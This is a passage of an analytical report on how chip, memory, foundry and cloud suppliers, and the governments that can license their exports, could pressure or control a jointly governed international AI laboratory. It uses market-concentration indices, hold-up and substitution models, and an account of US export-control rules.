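# Leverage of chip and cloud suppliers over a joint international AI project

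## What a joint AI project must buy and who sells it

A joint international AI project is a laboratory or computing facility for advanced AI that several states fund and govern together. Its supporters hope it will let countries help build the most capable ("frontier") models that they could not build alone, and keep any single government from controlling the result. A charter, usually a treaty, sets out who votes, who may join, what the project trains and who receives the finished model.

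The charter binds only its members, not Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, or the Taiwanese company that manufactures them, or a government that has to license their export. So a project with carefully balanced votes may still depend, for every model it trains, on firms that never signed the charter and on governments that hold one vote or none. Could those firms and governments use that dependence to control the project from outside its charter? What would it cost to depend on them less?

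Some joint AI projects already have a name and a budget. On 2 December 2026, seven European states and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, a shared research laboratory that will draw on public computing capacity and private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The European Union also wants more computing capacity in general, and in July it invited bids for seven very large AI data centres, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). A consortium led by the United States is still only a proposal. The research group Forethought used Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organisation, as a model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), and drafted a treaty along those lines in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).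 These plans differ greatly in who would govern, but much less in which suppliers they would need.

### From design software to a working data centre

The main thing a joint AI project must buy is accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, follows one accelerator from its specification to its use, and cites OECD figures that production involves more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. If one input is missing, output can stop at a much later step even when every other input is in stock.

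| Step | Main firms | Home states |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia; also AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other factory tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Wafers and photoresists | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Japan |
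| Fabrication | TSMC; also Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC; also Amkor, SPIL | Taiwan, United States |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Wistron | Taiwan |
| Network and software stack | Nvidia | United States |
| Cloud operation | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States |

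Work on a chip begins with electronic design automation, the software engineers use to lay out, simulate and check billions of transistors. A chip designer cannot easily switch to another program, because the tools, libraries, engineers' skills and factory's process specifications all have to work together. Nvidia designs its accelerators with this software but owns no chip factory.

The factory needs machines that print the circuit onto silicon. The machines for the finest patterns use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes them. The factory also needs tools for depositing, etching, cleaning and inspecting. Marciniak stresses that these tools complement each other, so a plant that has one class of machine but lacks another cannot produce chips. The machines also require service engineers, spare parts and constant adjustment, which gives toolmakers leverage over the factory long after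 the sale. Materials are a less visible risk. Even a cheap chemical can hold up production if it has to meet extreme purity standards and a new supplier takes a long time to qualify.

TSMC then makes the processor. In parallel, one of three memory firms makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into a single accelerator, and TSMC is the main firm for this step too. A second factory for the processor would therefore not help much without a second packaging line.

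Some of this work is moving to the United States. NVIDIA's *Annual Review* (2026) describes chip manufacturing in Arizona with TSMC, packaging with Amkor and SPIL, and assembly of complete machines in Texas with Foxconn and Wistron. This makes a joint project less vulnerable to an earthquake or blockade in Taiwan, but more exposed to pressure from the US government, since more of the steps now take place there.

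AI chips now reach the data centre as part of a larger system. NVIDIA sells its Blackwell generation as a liquid-cooled system that links 72 accelerators with 36 ordinary processors. Its own NVLink technology connects the accelerators, and it also sells the InfiniBand and Spectrum-X equipment for the wider network. The building has to suit the racks. Saari and Wu (2026), in *Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe*, put the power draw of an AI rack at 100 to 150 kilowatts, against 12 to 15 in a traditional data centre, and newer systems may need 600 or more. The choice of chip therefore largely determines the network, and probably the cooling.

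A software stack of drivers, compilers and libraries connects the model's code to the chip. Nvidia's is called CUDA and is twenty years old. In its letter to shareholders, Nvidia says that one of its deepest moats is the confidence CUDA gives customers, which suggests that a buyer would find it hard to switch to another supplier.

Finally, a joint project needs someone to run the machines. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) places the cloud companies between the hardware makers and the model developers, and notes that a single firm often fills several roles. Google designs accelerators, rents them out and trains its own models on them, so a joint project renting from Google would be the customer of a rival.

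The project would sign contracts with only a few of these companies. It would buy nothing from ASML. If the Dutch government wanted to use ASML to put pressure on the project, it would have to put pressure on TSMC and all of TSMC's customers, including American firms. The effect would also be delayed, since chips already in the data centre would keep working. Only the accelerator vendor, the server supplier and the cloud company could quickly single out the project, because they know which customer they are supplying. The practical way for a government further up the chain to target one buyer is to make those firms refuse to supply it, and export rules can serve that purpose.

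### Owning the chips and renting them

A project can buy accelerators and put them in its own building, or rent time on someone else's. The usual providers are the hyperscalers, the few firms that own and rent out very large data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Renting is quicker to start, and the provider carries the risk that the hardware goes out of date. But the provider also controls the power supply, the physical access and the account, and a project that loses its account loses access to the hardware.

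A project that owns its machines can't be cut off in that way, and its staff can start a training run without asking anybody. NVIDIA advertises "air-gapped" installations, which are disconnected from outside networks, for customers who care about sovereignty and control. Other arrangements fall between owning and renting, such as leasing data centre space for machines the project owns, or renting from a smaller specialist provider, known as a neocloud.

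The middle options offer less independence than they seem to. Saari and Wu studied nineteen alternative AI cloud providers in Europe and found that most had a strategic partnership with Nvidia, which had also invested in some of them. Many of the largest neoclouds depend on overflow work from the hyperscalers they hope to compete with. Saari and Wu conclude, admitting to slight exaggeration, that Europe's search for sovereignty is mostly shifting its dependence from the American clouds to the American chip maker.

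Saari and Wu also describe a problem they call "handover blindness", which a joint project could easily repeat. European public money has paid for supercomputers on which companies train models, but the companies then run the finished models for users on American hyperscalers. A project that owned its training cluster and rented everything else would control how the model was made, while a cloud company controlled its daily use. If the charter promises access to all members, the project would have to provide that access through the infrastructure it rents.

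Even a project that owns all its hardware must keep buying, because chips, cables and pumps fail and the replacements come from the vendor or its partners. It also needs software updates, both to fix bugs and to improve performance. NVIDIA tells customers that better libraries and compilers will make their existing machines faster for years, so a buyer that lost access to updates would fall behind others with the same hardware.

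The largest recurring purchase is the next generation of chips. Saari and Wu report that Nvidia aims to launch a new product every 12 to 18 months, and that AI hardware loses its value over two to six years, compared with five to ten for conventional cloud equipment. If a project bought a cluster and kept it for five years, three to five newer products would come out in that time. How much this matters depends on the project's purpose. Chip owners argue that older accelerators stay useful for less demanding work, and Saari and Wu advise governments to buy slightly behind the newest generation to save money and keep their independence. That advice is sensible for a university computing centre but much harder to follow for a laboratory whose purpose is to keep up with the frontier. Such a laboratory would return to the vendor every year or two, and each purchase would give the vendor or its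 government a new chance to set terms.

### Leverage, capture and four things a supplier might do

Leverage here means a supplier's ability to change a buyer's decisions by threatening to withhold, delay, degrade or reprice supply. The threat can be unspoken, but it must be believable, and the buyer must be unable to find a good substitute in time.

Losing the supply of an input is often a greater threat than a rise in its price. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, shows why with a standard result from cost theory: if an input makes up a share θ of a product's unit cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the unit cost by θ percent. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, is a negligible share of a chip's cost, so even a steep price rise barely changes that cost, but those chips cannot be made without it. Accelerators would make up a large part of a joint project's whole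 budget, so both a higher price and a loss of supply would hurt the project.

Forethought lists a threat to withhold lithography machines as one way other countries might push the United States into a joint project.

Capture is narrower than leverage. It means that a supplier or supplier state in effect decides something the charter leaves to the project's governing body, such as who may join, what the project trains or who receives the model. A vendor that charges the project double has used leverage, but the members still run the project. If the members drop an applicant country because they expect Washington to refuse the export licence, that is capture, even if nobody threatened them. This kind of capture would be hard to detect afterwards, because the minutes would show a unanimous decision.

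A second article, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026), uses the term "private governance" for a similar situation, in which a firm's contracts and technical choices set conditions that the people affected can hardly negotiate. Marciniak thinks the risk is greatest when the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. A group of governments can bargain for notice periods and arbitration, so it should do better than an ordinary customer on opacity and review, but it has no obvious advantage in how much it needs the service or how easily it can replace the provider.

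There are four things a supplier or its government might actually do, and they call for different defences.

A supplier might stop the project by suspending a cloud account, refusing a shipment or ending repairs and updates. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, whose work Akimitsu draws on, call this the chokepoint effect, in which a state with authority over a central node in a network can shut others out of it. A project that rents its machines would lose them at once, while one that owns them would keep them but gradually fall behind.

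It might *attach conditions*, and continue supplying only if the project excludes people of a certain nationality, avoids a certain kind of research or shares its results. Cloud companies routinely do a mild version of this. Marciniak notes that terms of service can define which research is permitted and how long data may be kept. This action leads to capture more directly than the other three, because a condition can apply to the exact decision that the charter gave to the members.

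A supplier might put the project at the back of the queue, so that its chips come late even though no one has refused to sell them. New products come out every 12 to 18 months, so a year's delay can set the project back by most of a hardware generation. When chips and memory are scarce, the supplier can plausibly blame the shortage. The project would also be a small customer. The European laboratory starts with just over €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, while NVIDIA sold $194 billion of data-centre products in its 2026 financial year. Forethought counts a place at the front of this queue among the attractions of a joint project for the United States, which suggests that early delivery is valuable.

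A supplier might also *observe*. A cloud company can see when a training run starts, how many chips it uses and who logs in, and may see much more depending on the set-up. Farrell and Newman call the state version of this the panopticon effect. Observing is not leverage by itself, since it threatens nothing, but a supplier could use it to judge when one of the other three actions would hurt most. This worry is familiar in Europe. *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, names confidentiality of data and continuity of service as the core concerns about American clouds, and concludes that current "sovereign cloud" products resolve neither.

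### Why the evidence is indirect

No joint project yet runs at frontier scale. The European laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027, and the Intelsat-style consortium has no members. So there is no record of suppliers either putting pressure on such a project or holding back, and any assessment of their leverage has to rely on related evidence.

Market data and economic models can show how few alternatives a buyer has, but not whether a seller would exploit that. Statutes and export rules set out what a government may order a firm to do, which is often more than it does order. Engineering analysis can show what a vendor could physically do to machines it has already delivered. Real cut-offs from the past few years are the most vivid evidence, but they are a biased sample because threats that worked quietly never made the news. Earlier joint projects in other fields show how partners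 behaved when one country supplied the essential part, but those partners were not buying a product that becomes outdated in two years. The bills of organisations that run more than one vendor's chips give an idea of what independence costs. The plans for joint AI projects show which of these dangers their drafters noticed.

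## How much leverage market concentration gives a supplier

Market data is the easiest evidence to find, but it doesn't prove that a supplier has power over a buyer, even if that supplier is the only firm that makes a machine. Market share gives only a rough idea of how many other sellers the buyer could turn to. It doesn't show how much the buyer would lose by switching, or whether the supplier would ever force it to switch.

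### Shares at each layer

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of every firm's squared market share in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + ... + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds the squares of sellers' percentage market shares, so a market with one seller scores 10,000 and a market with a hundred equal sellers scores 100. American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The largest of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory has about 57 percent of the market. If the other two have 22 and 21 percent, the index is 57² + 22² + 21² = 4,174, which matches the value Akimitsu reports. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is 2.4 for high-bandwidth memory.

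The same calculation for the other layers, with 2025 market figures, gives this picture:

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Accelerators | 86% (top firm) | at least 7,396 | at most 1.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
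| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

Akimitsu gives no index for accelerators, so the score in that row is the square of the leading share alone, which makes it a minimum. The packaging score of 8,100 is also a minimum, because it is the square of the leading 90 percent share and leaves out the unnamed firms that share the other 10 percent. Several of the underlying shares are estimates by analysts and trade trackers. The cloud row is based on revenue from all cloud services, and those shares may differ from shares of AI computing.

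Akimitsu's main finding is that market concentration increases from cloud services back to chip factories, while public debate focuses on AI models. This is right when each firm is counted separately, but it understates the risk that cloud suppliers pose to a joint project, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all under US jurisdiction. Counted as one seller, their combined 63 percent share adds 3,969 (63²) to the concentration index, nearly three times the whole market's score when firms are counted separately. Akimitsu's index for model developers is also much higher by country than by firm, at above 5,000 compared with about 500.

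The accelerator share depends heavily on what one counts. Akimitsu puts one firm's share at 86 percent, and a Chinese press report, Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), gives Nvidia about 90 percent. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) says Nvidia supplies only about three-fifths of AI computing power. These figures may be compatible. *Who owns the world’s compute?*, by the AI hardware research group Epoch AI, credits Google with about a quarter of all computing power sold since 2022, and about three quarters of Google's holdings are its own TPU chips. TPUs that Google owns therefore make up roughly 19 percent of the world's AI computing power. Customers can rent these chips, but until recently could not buy them. Renters therefore have more choice than customers buying chips for their own buildings, who face a Nvidia share close to 90 percent.

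Market shares are also shifting. Huxiu reports that AMD's data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year to $6.7 billion a quarter, and that Google and Amazon have begun selling their chips to outsiders. According to The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*, AMD and other rivals were winning customers even before Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive.

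*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* measures concentration in another way, by counting relationships between organisations. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, started with 36 developers of large models. They ran Google searches for deals and partnerships in every month from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract the relationships from more than 13,000 documents. The cleaned map has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. The team checked 50 entries by hand and confirmed 45 in every detail. Of the other five, four had sources the team could no longer check, and one listed an established deal as proposed.

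Computing and hardware was the most concentrated part of the network that the researchers compared. The best-connected tenth of its companies had about 86 percent of the links. Nvidia had links to 165 organisations outside its own cluster of partners, and AMD, in second place, had 48. The researchers also ranked organisations by who supplies whom. TSMC ranked furthest upstream, and governments ranked at the bottom, where a joint project would start.

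The map's HHI for hardware is 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be only 540 on the scale used above. It can't be compared with the market figures, because a multibillion-dollar chip order and a small partnership with a start-up can each count as one link. The map also leaves out private contracts. It is better for seeing which firms everyone depends on than for judging how strong that dependence is.

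### Who has the chips, and who gets the next ones

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. To add up different chips, it converts each into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, based on peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic. This ignores differences in how well the chips suit particular work.

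Two of the leading AI developers own very little of this stock of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists OpenAI as renting mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. So a laboratory can reach the frontier on rented machines. However, these two are unusual because cloud companies that rent to them have also invested in them. The supply-chain map found reports of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in all 48 months it covers, and of investment between Google and Anthropic in 40. A cloud company that cut off a developer it had invested in would damage its own investment. A joint project would not have that protection unless it sold the cloud company a stake, which most treaties would probably rule out.

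Owning a large stock of chips today does not protect a laboratory for long either. The world total tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so an owner that bought nothing that year ended it with a third of its former share. Leverage therefore depends on the allocation of new chips. Nvidia's data-centre sales came to $107.6 billion, or about $1.2 billion a day, in the quarter it reported in November 2026. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) attributes $60.1 billion of that total to hyperscalers and $47.5 billion to all other customers. If the European Future AI Initiative spent its whole starting budget on Nvidia hardware, it would account for roughly one day of sales.

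Four or five customers have provided about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue since 2024, according to Epoch AI, which also assumes that hyperscalers pay less per chip than the average buyer. Nvidia can favour some buyers while still selling to all of them, for example by changing its financing terms. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, notes that Nvidia tightened its financing for smaller cloud companies, and that the non-hyperscaler share of its sales then slipped from 45.3 to 44.1 percent in one quarter, though a change that small could easily have other causes.

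How memory and packaging capacity is divided among customers is harder to find out because the contracts are private. Marciniak points out that large firms can reserve scarce capacity years ahead, and Huxiu reports that Nvidia has secured advanced manufacturing capacity through its long relationship with TSMC. A joint project that plans to use a second vendor could therefore find that the vendor has an excellent chip but cannot deliver it because Nvidia reserved the packaging capacity first. Outsiders cannot tell how likely this is without seeing the contracts, so a joint project should ask any second vendor to show its memory and packaging reservations before relying on it.

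### Hold-up at renewal

Before a project chooses a vendor, several firms compete for the order. Once it has chosen, it trains its staff, writes its software and builds its cooling around one firm's machines, and those investments are worth less with any other supplier. The vendor can then ask for better terms, a danger economists call "hold-up". Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian analysed it in 1978. Oliver Williamson called the change from many possible partners to one the "fundamental transformation".

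In a hypothetical case, a joint facility is worth €10 billion to its members if it stays with its present vendor, but only €6 billion if it has to switch, because switching means losing months of work and rewriting software. When the contract comes up for renewal, the members are better off accepting any demand that costs them less than €4 billion. The vendor may not get all of that, since it also loses something if talks fail. If the two sides split the €4 billion evenly, the members give up €2 billion.

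Now suppose that the project had spent its first years keeping its software able to run on a second vendor's chips. The facility would then be worth €9 billion after a switch, so only €1 billion would be exposed, and an even split would cost the members €500 million. The preparation would save them €1.5 billion if a hold-up were certain, and an average of €500 million if the chance were one in three. Whether it is worth doing depends on the cost of porting.

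The demand may be for something other than money. Say the vendor's government wants the project to turn away an applicant country, and the members think that country's participation is worth €3 billion. If the project has not done the porting work, switching would cost €4 billion, so the members would do better to give in. The porting work lowers that cost to €1 billion, which makes refusing the better choice. A second source can therefore protect the charter even if the project never buys chips from it.

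A long contract only partly limits a supplier's leverage. It can fix the price and delivery of today's accelerators, but a five-year contract would also have to cover several chips that nobody has designed yet, and the parties can't write detailed terms for those. Klein, Crawford and Alchian thought firms often solve this problem by buying their supplier, but buying Nvidia is not a realistic option for a joint project.

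Economists disagree about how often hold-up happens. In the most famous case, Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors in the 1920s, supposedly exploited its position. Ronald Coase re-examined the history in 2000 and concluded that it had not. The €4 billion is therefore the most the vendor could demand, and predicting its actual demand would require explaining why sellers so often ask for less than they could get.

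### What it costs to lose a supplier

The example assumed a loss of €4 billion. A standard formula estimates such losses from the share of the buyer's budget that goes to the supplier and how well other products can replace the supplier's.

Suppose the project uses accelerators from several vendors, and that they are imperfect substitutes. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily the project moves between them. If σ is 3, a 1 percent rise in one vendor's relative price leads the project to use about 3 percent less of its chips relative to the others. The lowest cost of one unit of computing is then

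P = (a₁p₁^(1−σ) + a₂p₂^(1−σ) + ...)^(1/(1−σ))

where p is each vendor's price and a is a weight for how useful its chips are. Each term's part of the sum equals that vendor's share of the project's spending. Refusing to sell has the same effect as charging an infinite price, and if σ is greater than 1, an infinite price reduces the vendor's term to zero. So if the lost vendor had share s, the sum shrinks to (1 − s) of its old size, and the cost of computing is multiplied by

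(1 − s)^(−1/(σ−1))

With σ = 3, losing a vendor that had 90 percent of the project's spending multiplies the cost of computing by about 3.2, so a project with a fixed budget could afford less than a third of the computing it had before. Losing a vendor with 50 percent of the spending multiplies the cost by 1.4, and losing one with 30 percent multiplies it by 1.2.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, use the same expression to measure the power of one country over another. They point out that it is steep near full control. With σ = 3, cutting a supplier's share from 95 to 85 percent lowers the multiplier from 4.5 to 2.6, while going from 50 to 40 percent only lowers it from 1.41 to 1.29. The first small order to a second vendor therefore reduces dependence the most. This helps a project with little money, provided that the hardware it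 orders is a usable substitute. A few racks that nobody has ever trained a model on would count towards the second vendor's share of spending without being one.

The model in *International Power* (2025) uses a simpler measure. It averages the share of imports that come from the coercing country across sectors, giving more weight to goods that are hard to replace. When the share s is small, the two approaches nearly agree, because the logarithm of the multiplier above is close to s/(σ−1). With σ = 3 and a share of 30 percent, the logarithm is 0.18 and s/(σ−1) is 0.15. At 90 percent they are 1.15 and 0.45, so an average of shares badly understates dependence on a near-monopolist, which is the case that matters for accelerators.

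Everything so far has used σ = 3, and there is no good evidence for that number. Clayton and colleagues use 6 for goods and most services and 1.78 for financial services, and call this kind of elasticity notoriously difficult to estimate. The choice makes an enormous difference:

| Share of spending lost | σ = 1.78 | σ = 3 | σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19.1 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.15 |
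| 30% | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.07 |

Losing the dominant vendor could be catastrophic or could only cause a large budget overrun, depending on the elasticity of substitution between vendors (σ), which nobody has measured well for frontier chips. It presumably also differs between users. A laboratory whose engineers already work with two software stacks can substitute more easily than one that has only used CUDA, so porting work in effect raises σ.

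The formula also assumes that the buyer has had time to rearrange its purchases and that other vendors' prices stay the same. Clayton and colleagues say that they are measuring the medium run. In the first weeks after a cut-off, the buyer may not be able to substitute at all. As σ falls towards 1, the multiplier goes to infinity, which in the model means that work stops. The constant-price assumption is reasonable for a single small buyer, but only while the other vendors have chips to spare.

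The variable s is the seller's share of the project's own spending, which can differ from its share of the world market. Nvidia could have 86 percent of the market and 40 percent of the project's spending. Albert Hirschman, one of the two economists the index is named after, devised his version in 1945 to measure how concentrated a country's trade was among its partners. A joint project could use it to measure how concentrated its spending is among its suppliers, and the result would be more useful than any of the market figures in the first table.

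### Two chip designers and one foundry

Suppose the project splits its accelerator budget evenly between Nvidia and AMD, as the formula implies it should. With σ = 3, the loss from being cut off by either designer is now a factor of 1.4. But TSMC makes both companies' leading chips. At the foundry level, one supplier still accounts for all of the project's spending, so s = 1 and the formula has no finite value. Adding Google's TPUs as a third option would not change this, since TSMC makes those as well.

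Two designers can stand in for each other, but the steps in making an accelerator cannot. In the simplest case,

finished accelerators = min(processors, memory sets, packaging slots)

and whichever input is scarcest sets the total. Diversifying at one step does nothing for the others. Marciniak makes a similar point about AI models: a customer may see several products on offer, all of which depend on the same cloud or the same chip supplier.

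A second chip designer is still worth having because it protects the project if Nvidia raises prices, ships a faulty generation of chips, or serves other customers first. It does not reduce the leverage of TSMC, the foundry, although TSMC, like ASML, could hardly use that leverage against a single laboratory.

The suppliers' home government is the more serious problem. Nvidia and AMD are both American, so a single US rule could stop both from supplying the project at once. For that threat, s is the combined share of every vendor whose sales the government can restrict. Clayton and colleagues similarly calculate power twice, once for the United States alone and once for a coalition that adds the euro area, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Every main supplier in an accelerator's production chain is based in that coalition, so full control is possible in principle. But the coalition also includes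 most of the governments likely to join a project with the United States or Europe, and they would have to help threaten their own project.

### How states turn dependence into influence

Hirschman's 1945 book argued that trade gives a large country influence over a small one because the trade matters much more to the small country. Interrupting it would be a disaster for the small country but only a nuisance for the large one, so the small country's government accommodates the large one without being threatened. Hirschman had in mind Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. The joint project's relationship with Nvidia is just as unequal, since their trade provides nearly all of the project's computing but only a day's sales for Nvidia.

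Farrell and Newman updated this idea in 2019 under the name "weaponised interdependence". Hirschman looked at trade between pairs of countries, while they look at the structure of the whole network. Networks tend to develop hubs, because each new member wants to connect where everyone else already is. Farrell and Newman argue that a state can use a hub to cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or to observe them (the panopticon effect). They add that the state needs both legal authority over the hub and the laws and agencies to use it. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. The United States obtained data from SWIFT to trace terrorist funds, and Western governments later had Iranian banks disconnected from it.

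The two effects conflict, because a cloud company that suspends the project's account can no longer see what the project is doing, and the project will move to machines that the company can't see either. A government that mainly wants to know how far the joint laboratory has got may therefore prefer to leave it connected. This makes observation more likely than suspension in ordinary times, and it is also harder for the members to notice.

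In the model of Clayton and colleagues, governments first choose how much to protect themselves, and then the dominant country, the hegemon, makes its demands. A target accepts as long as complying leaves it better off than losing access would. The hegemon's power is therefore the gap between what the target has if it complies and what it has if it refuses. The hegemon can widen that gap by making refusal more damaging or by making cooperation more attractive, as discounted chips and early delivery would. A generous offer to a joint project can thus be sincere and still increase the project's dependence, especially if it comes with a request to stop funding a home-grown alternative.

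The targeted countries respond by subsidising their own suppliers or restricting foreign ones. Because each ignores the effect on the others, the model predicts that they will do too much of this and end up with many small systems that work worse than the shared one. Governments that coordinate through one joint project might avoid some of that waste. In the model, a hegemon that credibly promises to limit its demands also keeps more influence in the long run, because other countries stay in its network. This is the best theoretical argument that Washington might agree to binding supply guarantees.

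In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, an earlier model by the same economists, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, power comes from the ability to coordinate threats across many relationships. The formula for losing a chip supplier covers only chips, but a government could threaten a member's chip supply together with its access to markets or finance. The total pressure on that member could then be much larger than anything the laboratory stands to lose.

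This leverage may be a greater worry for a project among allies of the United States than for one that includes its rivals. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that governments get more from threatening allies than rivals, although they are quicker to threaten rivals because they care less about the harm. A rival expects more conflicts later and fears that conceding now will weaken it and invite further demands, so it holds out even when this does it considerable harm. An ally has less reason to think this way and gives in more readily to avoid the damage. Drezner also pointed out that the most successful threats never turn into sanctions, because the target concedes first.

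If Drezner is right, a project made up of close American allies is the easiest kind to influence, and the influence would leave the least evidence. However, his argument depends on the ally expecting few future disputes. A laboratory that has to renew its supply every year or two knows another negotiation is coming soon, and after a couple of bad experiences its members might start behaving more like rivals.

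### When a threat is credible

Market shares alone don't show whether any of these models applies. A supplier may be able to ruin a customer but not want to, or it may stand to lose so much by doing so that the customer can safely ignore the threat. Akimitsu points out that a firm with a high market share may not be able to charge more if the buyer is also powerful or if new firms can easily enter the market.

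The most obvious cost to a supplier of refusing an order is the lost sale. Huxiu gives Nvidia's profit margin as 75 percent, so a cancelled order of €1 billion would cost it about €750 million in profit if the chips went unsold. But Huxiu also reports that cloud companies are building data centres faster than chip supply is growing, so another customer would take the order. Refusing to supply a small buyer therefore costs almost nothing in a shortage, which makes the threat believable when it would not be in a glut.

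Damage to its reputation would cost a supplier far more. If one arbitrary refusal led Nvidia's other customers to move 1 percent of their purchases elsewhere, Nvidia would lose over $1 billion in sales a quarter. Many of those customers have an alternative, since the hyperscalers already design their own chips. Tunguz argues that Nvidia needs buyers other than the hyperscalers because those buyers are not building a replacement for its products. A joint laboratory would be one such buyer. A vendor acting for purely commercial reasons therefore has good grounds to treat a joint project well, or at least to avoid an open quarrel with it.

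This reasoning doesn't apply to two kinds of threat. When a government makes the threat, it doesn't lose the revenue, and the vendor can tell customers it had no choice. The government's own industry will complain, though, and foreign buyers may start avoiding the whole country's products. The other kind is a delay, which the supplier can blame on the shortage, so other customers have no reason for alarm. Slow delivery harms the supplier least, although an open refusal does the most damage to the buyer.

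A supplier's threat works only if the harm arrives before the buyer can adapt. Suppose the project would need nine months to move to another vendor. If it rents its machines and the provider can close the account within days, it faces nearly nine months without computing power. If it owns a cluster that will stay competitive for another year, it can refuse the demand and keep training while it moves. A stock of spare parts also gives the project time. Such measures can make a serious threat tolerable even if every supplier's market share stays the same.

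Williamson suggested a more direct remedy in 1983. He argued that firms support their agreements by each putting something valuable at risk, much as medieval rulers exchanged hostages to secure treaties. A vendor might invest in equipment that only the joint project can use, or post a bond that it forfeits if deliveries stop without good reason. Governments have more to put at risk. In *International Power*, a target can also threaten to retaliate, so leverage depends on the difference between the two sides' dependence. Some members of a joint project may control supplies that the vendor's home country needs.

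Williamson also warned that a hostage should be valuable to the side that gives it and useless to the side that holds it, because otherwise the holder is tempted to keep it. Prepayment fails this test, since a project that pays a year ahead to reserve scarce memory gives the vendor cash, which the vendor can use. Prepaying may still be the only way to get a place in the queue, but the project should then ask the vendor for a bond in return and have a third party hold it.

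## What supplier governments can demand by law

A chip vendor must stop supplying a joint project if its government forbids the sale, even though it has commercial reasons to continue. For accelerators, the US government matters most. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence, meaning permission to send them to a particular foreign user. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules and reviews licence applications with the State, Defense and Energy departments.

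The Act lets BIS change these rules without consulting the public, and it bars most court challenges. BIS can also write privately to a single company and require a licence for a certain product or customer, as it did with chip-design software in 2025. An administration could therefore put pressure on a joint project without a new law or even a published rule.

### How American rules reach a foreign buyer

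BIS controls accelerators by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. Every accelerator that a frontier laboratory would want is well above the control threshold. Computers that contain such chips fall under the same controls, as BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026). High-bandwidth memory, factory tools and the related software have their own entries on the control list.

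Whether the sale of a listed item needs a licence depends on where the item is going, who will use it and what for. These conditions still apply after the item leaves the United States. If a Dutch laboratory moves an American accelerator to Malaysia, American law treats the move as a re-export, which may need its own licence. Handing the chip to a different user in the same country can count as a controlled transfer.

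American rules can cover a chip that has never been in the United States. Under the "foreign direct product" rule, BIS claims authority over a foreign-made chip if its maker used certain American technology or software, or made it in a factory whose main equipment is a product of such technology. TSMC's factories use American tools, and its customers use American design software. In December 2024 BIS extended this kind of authority to more foreign-made items and added entries for memory and factory tools to its export control list, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). A joint project would therefore not escape American control by ordering a powerful accelerator from a European designer that has its chips made at TSMC.

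BIS also looks at who owns the user. Since November 2023, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) has required companies to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to any organisation that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. About twenty countries are under embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A supplier therefore needs a licence to sell these chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Germany, but not to a German firm.

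### How fast the terms change

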